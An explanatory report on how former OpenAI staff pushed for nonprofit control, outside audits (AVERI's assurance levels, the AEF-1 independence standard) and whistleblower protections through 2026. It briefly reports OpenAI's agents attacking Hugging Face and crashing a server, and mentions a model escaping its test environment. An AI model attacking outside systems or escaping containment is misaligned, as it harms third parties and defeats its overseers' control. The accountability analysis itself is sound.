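OpenAI justified the restructuring mainly by saying it needed ordinary shares to compete for investors and staff. The letter argued that this would serve the mission only if the public was better off with OpenAI ahead of its rivals, and that nonprofit control was the best reason to think so. On this central point, someone who thinks a weaker OpenAI would leave AGI to companies with no duty to the public may reasonably accept losing nonprofit control so that OpenAI can keep up.

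The campaign addressed the attorneys general of Delaware and California because they could block the plan. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there. Both officials also stood to lose power, because their authority over the business came through the nonprofit's control of it. Under the plan, only large shareholders could have sued the new company for neglecting its public purpose, and there is no reported case of shareholders bringing such a suit.

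The letter relied on public documents, such as OpenAI's articles of incorporation, its website and Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress. The former employees could make their case without revealing secrets, as could the Manhattan Project scientists who argued about who should run atomic energy.

### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

Inside knowledge mattered more in an earlier court filing. Musk, who owned a rival AI lab, was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. On 11 April, a group of former employees asked the court to accept a brief opposing dismissal of his case. They wrote that nonprofit control was "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy and "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". People who had joined because of the promise of nonprofit control, or had used it to recruit others, were best placed to confirm this.

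OpenAI did not dispute the brief's description. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the brief to show that the 2019 structure had good safeguards. The brief's weakness was that it put the former employees on the same side as a competitor when OpenAI was saying that its critics echoed its competitors' arguments.

### What OpenAI conceded

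On 5 May, eighteen days after the open letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The campaign wanted to know what "control" meant. In a second letter, dated 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that directors of a public benefit corporation, no matter who appoints them, must balance its mission against shareholders' interests. If the nonprofit fired directors for putting profit first, their replacements would have the same duty. The letter asked the officials to have the mission's priority written into the new company's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company and sets its basic rules.

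OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. In return they obtained 20 commitments, by the campaign's count. The table compares the main ones with what the campaign requested in its two letters. The terms come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

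| The campaign's demand | The outcome |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit in all decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, but only on safety and security |
| The nonprofit can fire the company's directors | It alone appoints them and it can remove them. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove some |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing and assist | The company adopts the Charter, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation |
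| Most directors have no personal interest in the company | Most must be independent, as judged by the company's own board |
| The nonprofit's board has staff, money and information | The company must provide reasonable staff and resources free of charge |
| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice of major changes |
| Profits above a cap go to the public | No cap. The nonprofit gets 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |
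| The nonprofit governs AGI | Not agreed. Microsoft may sell products based on it |

The nonprofit also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can now take unresolved concerns to it. The committee can block a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings.

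The campaign called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, objects in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are supposed to oversee themselves. He prefers the terms California regulators set in 1992, when Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer, became a business and had to give 80% of its shares to a separate foundation.

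Ebrahim also criticises OpenAI for dropping the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. The deletion is weaker evidence that its goals changed, because the new wording matches the purpose in the nonprofit's 2020 certificate of incorporation.

### How much the campaign caused

The campaign did not put the issue on the officials' agenda. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the letter. She hired her own lawyers and financial advisers, and had already told the court in Musk's case that she was watching the issue.

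Musk's lawsuit also challenged the plan directly, and on 9 April a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk, a report that Not For Private Gain cites. When OpenAI announced its reversal in May, it credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The letter may have added to the pressure, but the nonprofit would probably have kept some form of control without it.

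The campaign has a better claim to credit for the safety rule. On 15 May OpenAI was still telling Bonta that the new company's directors would have to balance three interests, including shareholders'. By October they could consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, and the rule was in the certificate of incorporation, where the campaign had asked for it. The officials' lawyers could have thought of the rule themselves, since the old subsidiary's operating agreement contained a similar one. But the campaign had given them a specific remedy and the legal reasoning for it while the terms were still open.

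In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Whitmer mentions another possible sign of influence. The officials used "primacy", a word the campaign had used that is not a standard legal term. This is poor evidence, because OpenAI had boasted of the "primacy of the mission" on its own website years earlier.

He told the podcast that nobody is likely to ever know how much outside pressure mattered, and he gave the attorneys general and their staff a lot of credit. In his view, the advocates encouraged the officials to stand up to a rich opponent and explained why dull questions of corporate governance mattered if AGI was possible. The officials could demand company records that the campaign never saw. The advocates' role was close to that of Finance Watch in Brussels, where lawmakers who already wanted to act used the group's expertise.

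The former employees' share of the credit is even smaller, because lawyers from outside OpenAI did much of the work on the legal argument. Hedley and his former colleagues made the campaign newsworthy and could tell officials that people inside OpenAI had taken the nonprofit's promises seriously.

### Subpoenas to the critics

While the officials were negotiating, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that OpenAI served subpoenas in early August on both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The company wanted his private messages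 about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. He kept quiet about the subpoena until the governor had signed the bill.

OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025). OpenAI asked for all his communications with journalists, lawmakers, other advocacy groups and former OpenAI employees, The Decoder reports. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked, he would gladly have told it that Musk did not fund him.

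Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine and said the company wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, and he denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask who was funding its critics, since Musk was both suing it and competing with it, but its subpoenas demanded much more than funding information. A request for every message from former employees could frighten off the people a watchdog needs to hear from, even if a court later narrowed it. The legal burden is also much greater for a one-person group than for a company with OpenAI's lawyers. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news coverage of the dispute. The subpoenas did not silence Encode, though, and Calvin signed both of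 the campaign's later reports.

### The review of September 2026

In September 2026, as OpenAI's first public report on its mission was coming due, Not For Private Gain (2026) published its own review of the 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI was complying with five and presumed it was complying with eight more. It rated three as potentially broken, one as partly met, and three as uncertain or not yet due.

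The eight presumptions show the drawback of working without access. METR could read OpenAI's records but had to let the company remove material from its report. Not For Private Gain had no such restriction, but it was written without access to the contract that defines the safety committee's powers or to any record of the attorneys general's meetings with OpenAI.

The review's main concern was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The review questions whether the company was considering only its mission, as it had promised, and whether anyone had told the safety committee. Those are good questions, but the attack is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because staff can make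 a bad safety decision through carelessness, without weighing shareholders' profits.

The criticisms of the nonprofit's resources are better supported. It had no chief executive and, as far as the public record showed, nobody whose job was to help the committee oversee the company. OpenAI had until late October to move a second director off the company's board, and had not yet done so. Six of the nonprofit's ten directors had business ties to OpenAI or its market. OpenAI also had not updated its main policy on dangerous models since April 2025. That policy promised an update before any model reached a "critical" level of risk, and by September OpenAI had given its Astra model that rating for cyberattacks.

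OpenAI's directors described the arrangement more favourably at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. This is the best sign that the committee affects OpenAI's conduct. But the committee could already delay releases before the restructuring, so Kolter's testimony does not show that the attorneys general's terms made the difference. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". OpenAI has since said that it is strengthening its safeguards and updating the policy, and that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

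Five people from Encode and Whitmer's group wrote the review, and none of the former employees signed it. People who never worked at OpenAI have therefore taken over checking its promises.

### *AI 2027* and the search for readers

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees who signed the open letter, worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement when he left. He runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI rather than asking officials for rulings.

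Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, came out two weeks before the open letter. Kokotajlo wrote it with four co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company's AI agents take over its research and far surpass human experts by the end of 2027. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds AI that people can control.

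In May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Even after reading the scenario, he saw the race with China as a reason not to stop, which is the reasoning that leads to disaster in its first ending.

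No law or company policy can be traced to *AI 2027*, but its influence would be hard to detect, because a forecast may change what officials worry about without its wording appearing in a rule. It is also unclear how much the scenario draws on Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. He first became known as a forecaster for *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay from 2021, before he joined the company. His resignation probably did more to attract journalists than to improve the forecast.

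## AVERI and who pays for nonprofits founded by former lab staff

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 after seven years there as a policy researcher and adviser. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants outside experts to audit every leading AI lab. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that the labs "kind of write their own rules" about working with outsiders.

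AVERI does not sell audits. Brundage calls it a think tank and expects accounting firms, testing companies or startups to do the auditing. AVERI studies how audits should work and tries to persuade insurers, investors, business customers and lawmakers to demand them. This avoids a conflict of interest, because a group that sold audits would profit from a law that required them. It also lets AVERI do most of its work without a lab's permission, which METR cannot. The separation is not complete, since Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for pilot audits with companies to show that better methods are feasible.

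### Four levels of assurance

AVERI launched with a long paper by 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as outside experts using non-public information to verify a lab's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

The word "audit" can mean anything from two weeks of testing to years of inspection, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are very rough.

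| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, plus a little internal information | Gaps between written policy and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Logs, decision records, safety documents and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
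| 3: high | Several years | Every model, decision and relevant member of staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but would take the company's word for most other things. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers actually use. That should expose careless work and cherry-picked results, but a company that set out to lie could probably still deceive the auditor. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to detect such deception. The authors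 think level 4 might one day be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they thought neither level was feasible yet.

They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators fall short of level 2. Transluce has six weeks, which is only long enough for level 1. Apollo has four months, which is long enough for level 2, but a level 2 auditor interviews staff across safety, security, policy and product, and Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved.

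### AVERI's donors

At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to pay for 14 staff over two years. That budget of $6.5 million a year is about what the Center for Humane Technology spent in 2024 and four times what the Integrity Institute spent. The $7.5 million would cover 14 months with a full staff, but it would last longer because AVERI had only seven people at launch.

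Brundage says no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding. The most prominent donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Others include Halcyon Futures, the AI policy nonprofit Fathom, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator.

One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and writes AI standards. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer values audits as a way to check compliance with those standards. This gives it a commercial reason to want AVERI to succeed, just as arcade companies had one for supporting lower stakes in betting shops. That is no reason to think audits are a bad idea, but insurers may prefer audits that are cheap and easy to compare over ones that are hard to pass.

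AVERI also takes money from current and former employees of AI labs, as long as they are not executives. Brundage described them as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Their gifts are a modest sign that some insiders share his view. But many lab employees are paid partly in shares, so a donor could lose money if an audit went badly for their employer.

### Where the money comes from in 2026

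Groups like AVERI draw on a small pool of donors. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists its donors in unusual detail. According to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $195,000 in May 2026 and $451,000 in October. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who largely finances that fund, gave $600,000 of his own in January 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, gave $200,000 the same month. These sums are useful, but they arrive too irregularly for a group to promise a new employee three years' work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy "unpredictable and insufficient" for this purpose.

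Lab employees may soon matter much more as donors. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of that day. Some early employees must now have fortunes to give away. A watchdog that relied on their donations would be in an awkward position, because its income would rise and fall with the share price of a company it was supposed to criticise.

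The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could outspend every other funder. After the restructuring, it announced an initial $25 billion for health and what it calls AI resilience. One per cent of that would pay for AVERI's two-year plan 19 times over. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so an evaluator that depended on its grants while assessing OpenAI would, in practice, be close to taking OpenAI's money.

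Groups that refuse company money do not all refuse the same things:

- AVERI accepts free use of AI models but no cash from their developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it credits.
- METR accepted free computing but no payment for its investigation at OpenAI.
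- FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models, does paid consulting for companies and signs nondisclosure agreements. According to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, it is often unable to comment on its tests of unreleased models, but it will never sign away its freedom to comment on models that are publicly available.

Free computing is a smaller temptation than cash because it can't cover expenses like rent. But a group whose main work is testing models would face a large bill if a lab stopped providing it. AVERI, which mostly writes, could manage without it. Derek Webb avoided these problems by funding his gambling campaign himself, but few former lab researchers can afford to do that yet.

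### AEF-1 and its loopholes

The evaluators have written their own rules on independence. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AVERI is a founding member, and some of its staff helped write the standard. Under AEF-1, the company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR filled in the standard's checklist for its May 2026 report.

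Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, thinks this is nowhere near enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the first of his two blog posts about the forum, published on 28 November, traces the links between AI companies, wealthy donors and the forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires invest in the companies and fund charities, the charities pay for the evaluators, and staff move between all three. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that funds AVERI. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies had similar ties to their evaluators. He used AI extensively to draw his chart of the links, and asks readers to report mistakes.

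The links are real, but they do not all suggest the same bias. One of Bak-Coleman's main examples is Page Hedley, who went from OpenAI to a research centre and a charity, and now runs Guidelight, one of the forum's members. He also organised the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, so a critic could reasonably worry that he is biased against OpenAI, but hardly that he is beholden to it.

People involved in the forum replied to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), on 3 December. In it, he argues that the standard would miss conflicts of interest that scientific journals routinely ask about.

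His best point is about jobs. The checklist asks whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone with an offer from it. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. He gives three examples:

- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
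- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its May report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says the report's checklist does not mention his recent job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and appears among the contributors to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

All of this was public. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's report, and the other two cases rest on the men's own websites and an OpenAI document. METR therefore followed the general rule on disclosure, even though the specific question did not bring out the conflict. But disclosure does not settle whether the evaluator in the job talks should have worked on the assessment. The test in METR's policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust" in the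 result. Many people would, when an evaluator was negotiating with the company two weeks before it went public. The direction of the bias is harder to tell, because the finding that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research alarmed some readers and may have impressed investors.

A 48-month disclosure rule would be easy to add and would apply to many people. Brundage himself would have to declare his OpenAI job until October 2028. Barring people with recent lab experience would remove these groups' main advantage, whereas making them declare it would burden them very little. Pending job offers deserve stricter treatment, since an evaluator can leave the project until the talks are over. The problem will recur, because few people have the skills for this work and, as Kahn reports, the labs often lure them away with lucrative offers.

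Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 would not automatically stop one lab from controlling an evaluator that assesses its rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1, but Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements do not show any control. He also says the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, which is well known within the field, but an ordinary reader of an evaluation would not know it. Bak-Coleman expects evaluators to reply that some billionaires have since moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and answers that the public must also be able to see that evaluators are independent.

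His objection about future access is the hardest to fix, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and no checklist can remove that incentive. METR has admitted that concern about future access influenced how it wrote up its OpenAI investigation. Evaluators who work inside a lab also face social pressure to be gentle. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends.

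Bak-Coleman shows that AEF-1 includes too few questions. He does not show that any evaluation was wrong because of a conflict of interest, which would be very hard for an outsider to prove. Brundage had already conceded part of the argument in January, when he called AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and said the field needed a gold one. His paper recommends a mandatory waiting period for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor.

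### Who else could pay

Two main proposals would fund evaluators without letting each company choose its own. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded, suggests a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a common fund that the AI companies would pay into, with the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, providing the first instalment.

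A common fund would make it harder for one lab to punish an evaluator for a bad report. It would not protect evaluators from the labs as a group if the labs could close the fund or rewrite its rules. A levy would be safer, but a legislature would have to pass it.

### The Illinois law and the White House accord

Two official decisions in 2026 gave AVERI something it had asked for. In July Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires annual audits starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the requirement as the first in any state. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump. They promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump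 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

AVERI's work could have influenced the Illinois law, but Illinois would probably have passed something similar without it. The only evidence of influence is the timing. AVERI's paper came out six months before the law, and in April Brundage discussed the weaknesses of the California and New York laws, neither of which requires annual audits, on a Lawfare podcast, *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). The idea of outside audits was much older. Brundage had helped to propose them in a 2020 paper, while he was at OpenAI. In 2024, before AVERI existed, California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Illinois audit also looks more like an ordinary check on legal compliance than the deeper examination that AVERI recommends.

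The case that AVERI influenced the accord is weaker still. The accord followed the attack on Hugging Face, and came 17 days after Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs. It uses AVERI's preferred word, "auditor", where Amodei spoke of evaluators. But the accord's internal controls, external auditor and board committee are also what American listed companies already have for their accounts, so its drafters could have arrived at them without AVERI.

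The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. In December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company must hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their safety controls in place, so some auditors may start work before the companies have done so.

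Brundage warned of something like this at AVERI's launch, when he worried about auditors producing large numbers of poor audits "to meet unrealistic deadlines and turn a profit". The labs have promised audits without saying how thorough they will be, and AVERI's assurance levels may yet prove useful for asking them. If one of the six companies commits its new auditor to level 2, that would be the first good evidence that AVERI had changed what a lab does.

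## What former AI lab staff may lawfully disclose

Former employees may know things that an AI lab would not agree to show an outside auditor, but they risk a lawsuit if they disclose them. Most of the limits on what they can say come from contracts they signed with their employers, unlike the 1946 law on atomic secrets, whose rules on "restricted data" could bind anyone. The best-known fight over such a contract took place in the tobacco industry.

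### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, ran research and development at the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson from 1989 until the company fired him in March 1993. He had signed a confidentiality agreement. Later that year the company sued him for discussing his severance terms and suspended the pay and medical cover his family relied on. He settled by signing a stricter, lifelong agreement.

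In August 1995 Wigand recorded an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS had not signed his contract with Brown & Williamson, but its lawyers warned that the company could sue the network for encouraging him to break it, so in November CBS held the interview back.

Wigand disclosed what he knew despite the contract by testifying in court, since a private contract generally cannot excuse a witness from answering a court's questions. Mississippi was suing the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and its lawyers called him to testify. Brown & Williamson sued him in Kentucky for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets, and a judge there ordered him not to reveal what he knew. Mississippi's courts let the questioning go ahead, and on 29 November he testified under oath, knowing that Kentucky might jail him for it. He said that the company's chief executive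 had lied to Congress about nicotine.

The testimony was supposed to stay sealed, but the Wall Street Journal obtained and published it in January 1996. CBS broadcast its interview nine days later. Brown & Williamson dropped its lawsuit as part of the tobacco companies' 1997 settlement talks with the states.

Wigand strengthened a case that others had already started. Mississippi had sued in 1994, and thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents had leaked before he spoke. He later founded Smoke-Free Kids, a small nonprofit that warns children about tobacco, but no change in the industry can be traced to it. Most of his effect, like Frances Haugen's, came from evidence he could give only once.

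### Four restraints on a former employee

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a former employee from revealing confidential information, often for life. The agreement usually defines this broadly enough to cover unreleased models, internal arguments and accidents. It does not stop them from repeating public information or calling the company reckless.

A nondisparagement agreement forbids a former employee from criticising the company at all, even if every fact behind the criticism has appeared in a newspaper. For someone who wants to run a watchdog group, this is much worse than an NDA, which only deprives them of evidence.

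Trade secret law applies even to people who signed no confidentiality agreement. American federal law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method clearly qualifies, but an accident is a harder case, since rivals gain little from knowing that a model escaped its test environment. The law also covers anyone who uses a secret knowing that whoever shared it broke a duty of secrecy, so a nonprofit could be liable for using what its founder told it.

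The fourth restraint is financial. AI labs pay staff partly in shares, which are hard to sell while the company is private unless it arranges a sale. A company that decides who may take part can punish a critic by excluding them, without going to court. It loses most of this power when it goes public, as Anthropic did in November, because former staff can eventually sell on the open market.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

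OpenAI combined these restraints in the agreements it gave to departing staff. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the agreements forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign an exit agreement that banned him from criticizing OpenAI, even though refusing put his vested shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of those shares at nearly $2 million. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the threat to people's shares and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares. Within a week of the first news report, OpenAI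 said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former staff from the ban on criticism.

OpenAI changed its conduct quickly, but Kokotajlo's refusal alone would probably not have been enough, because the terms were still in force after he left. OpenAI gave way when Vox's story made them public, and it was also trying to hire people who could read about them. The change made later campaigns much safer. Nine former employees besides Page Hedley signed the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring in April 2025, and under the old terms they could have lost their shares for it.

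In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was little use to them because it protects people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers they feared were not illegal. They asked the labs to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
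- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support open criticism by staff
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

California has since required the largest labs to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which partly meets the letter's second request. The letter may not have prompted this rule, since anonymous reporting lines are common in other industries and lawmakers could have copied them from there. No American law has adopted the letter's last request.

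The release from the ban on criticism has had visible effects. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He could make that argument with facts about OpenAI's agents that were already public, so an NDA would matter only if he wanted to disclose something that wasn't.

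### The protections in December 2026

No single law covers AI whistleblowers in the United States. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, but private-sector staff must rely on several narrower laws. The table lists the main ones, along with European law and the bill now before Congress.

| Law | Are former staff covered? | What they may report | To whom |
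|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade secret immunity (2016) | Yes | A suspected violation of any law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
| Securities whistleblower rules | Yes, for reports to the regulator | Possible securities violations, such as misleading investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| California's SB 53 | Unclear | Breaches of SB 53; for some staff, catastrophic dangers too | The state attorney general, federal authorities, responsible people in the company |
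| New York labour law | Yes | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer or the authorities; the public in some cases |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to deal with serious dangers | Regulators, Congress, managers |

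The trade secret immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act applies to any "individual", whether or not they still work for the company. It protects them from trade secret claims under both state and federal law. It does not stop an employer from firing someone, and it has no provision on claims for breach of contract.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from talking to the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. The securities rules are weak protection for AI safety disclosures because a dangerous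 model is not a securities violation unless the company misled investors about it.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first of these laws written for AI labs. Under its protections, any employee may report a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a misleading statement the company has published about catastrophic risks, but only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

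California's SB 53 probably protects most staff whose work relates to safety, but a court could limit it to a few specialists, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the legal research group LawAI. The danger they disclose must also pose a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York's law covers serious harm to one person.

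The narrow coverage disappointed some people who had wanted whistleblower protection in the bill. One told the San Francisco Public Press, for its article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, that lawmakers had "winnowed down" the protection to certain people in certain parts of a company. The protection excludes contractors, although labs often hire them to test models for dangers.

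It is unclear how far SB 53 protects former staff. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) forbids a lab to enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, but does not mention people who have left. Someone fired for a report they made while employed clearly has a claim. If they show that the report contributed to the dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Someone who first speaks up a year after resigning would have to persuade a court that "employee" includes them.

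New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general labour law, which expressly covers former employees and independent contractors. The labour law probably gives people who worked in New York better protection than SB 53, but most leading labs have their headquarters in California.

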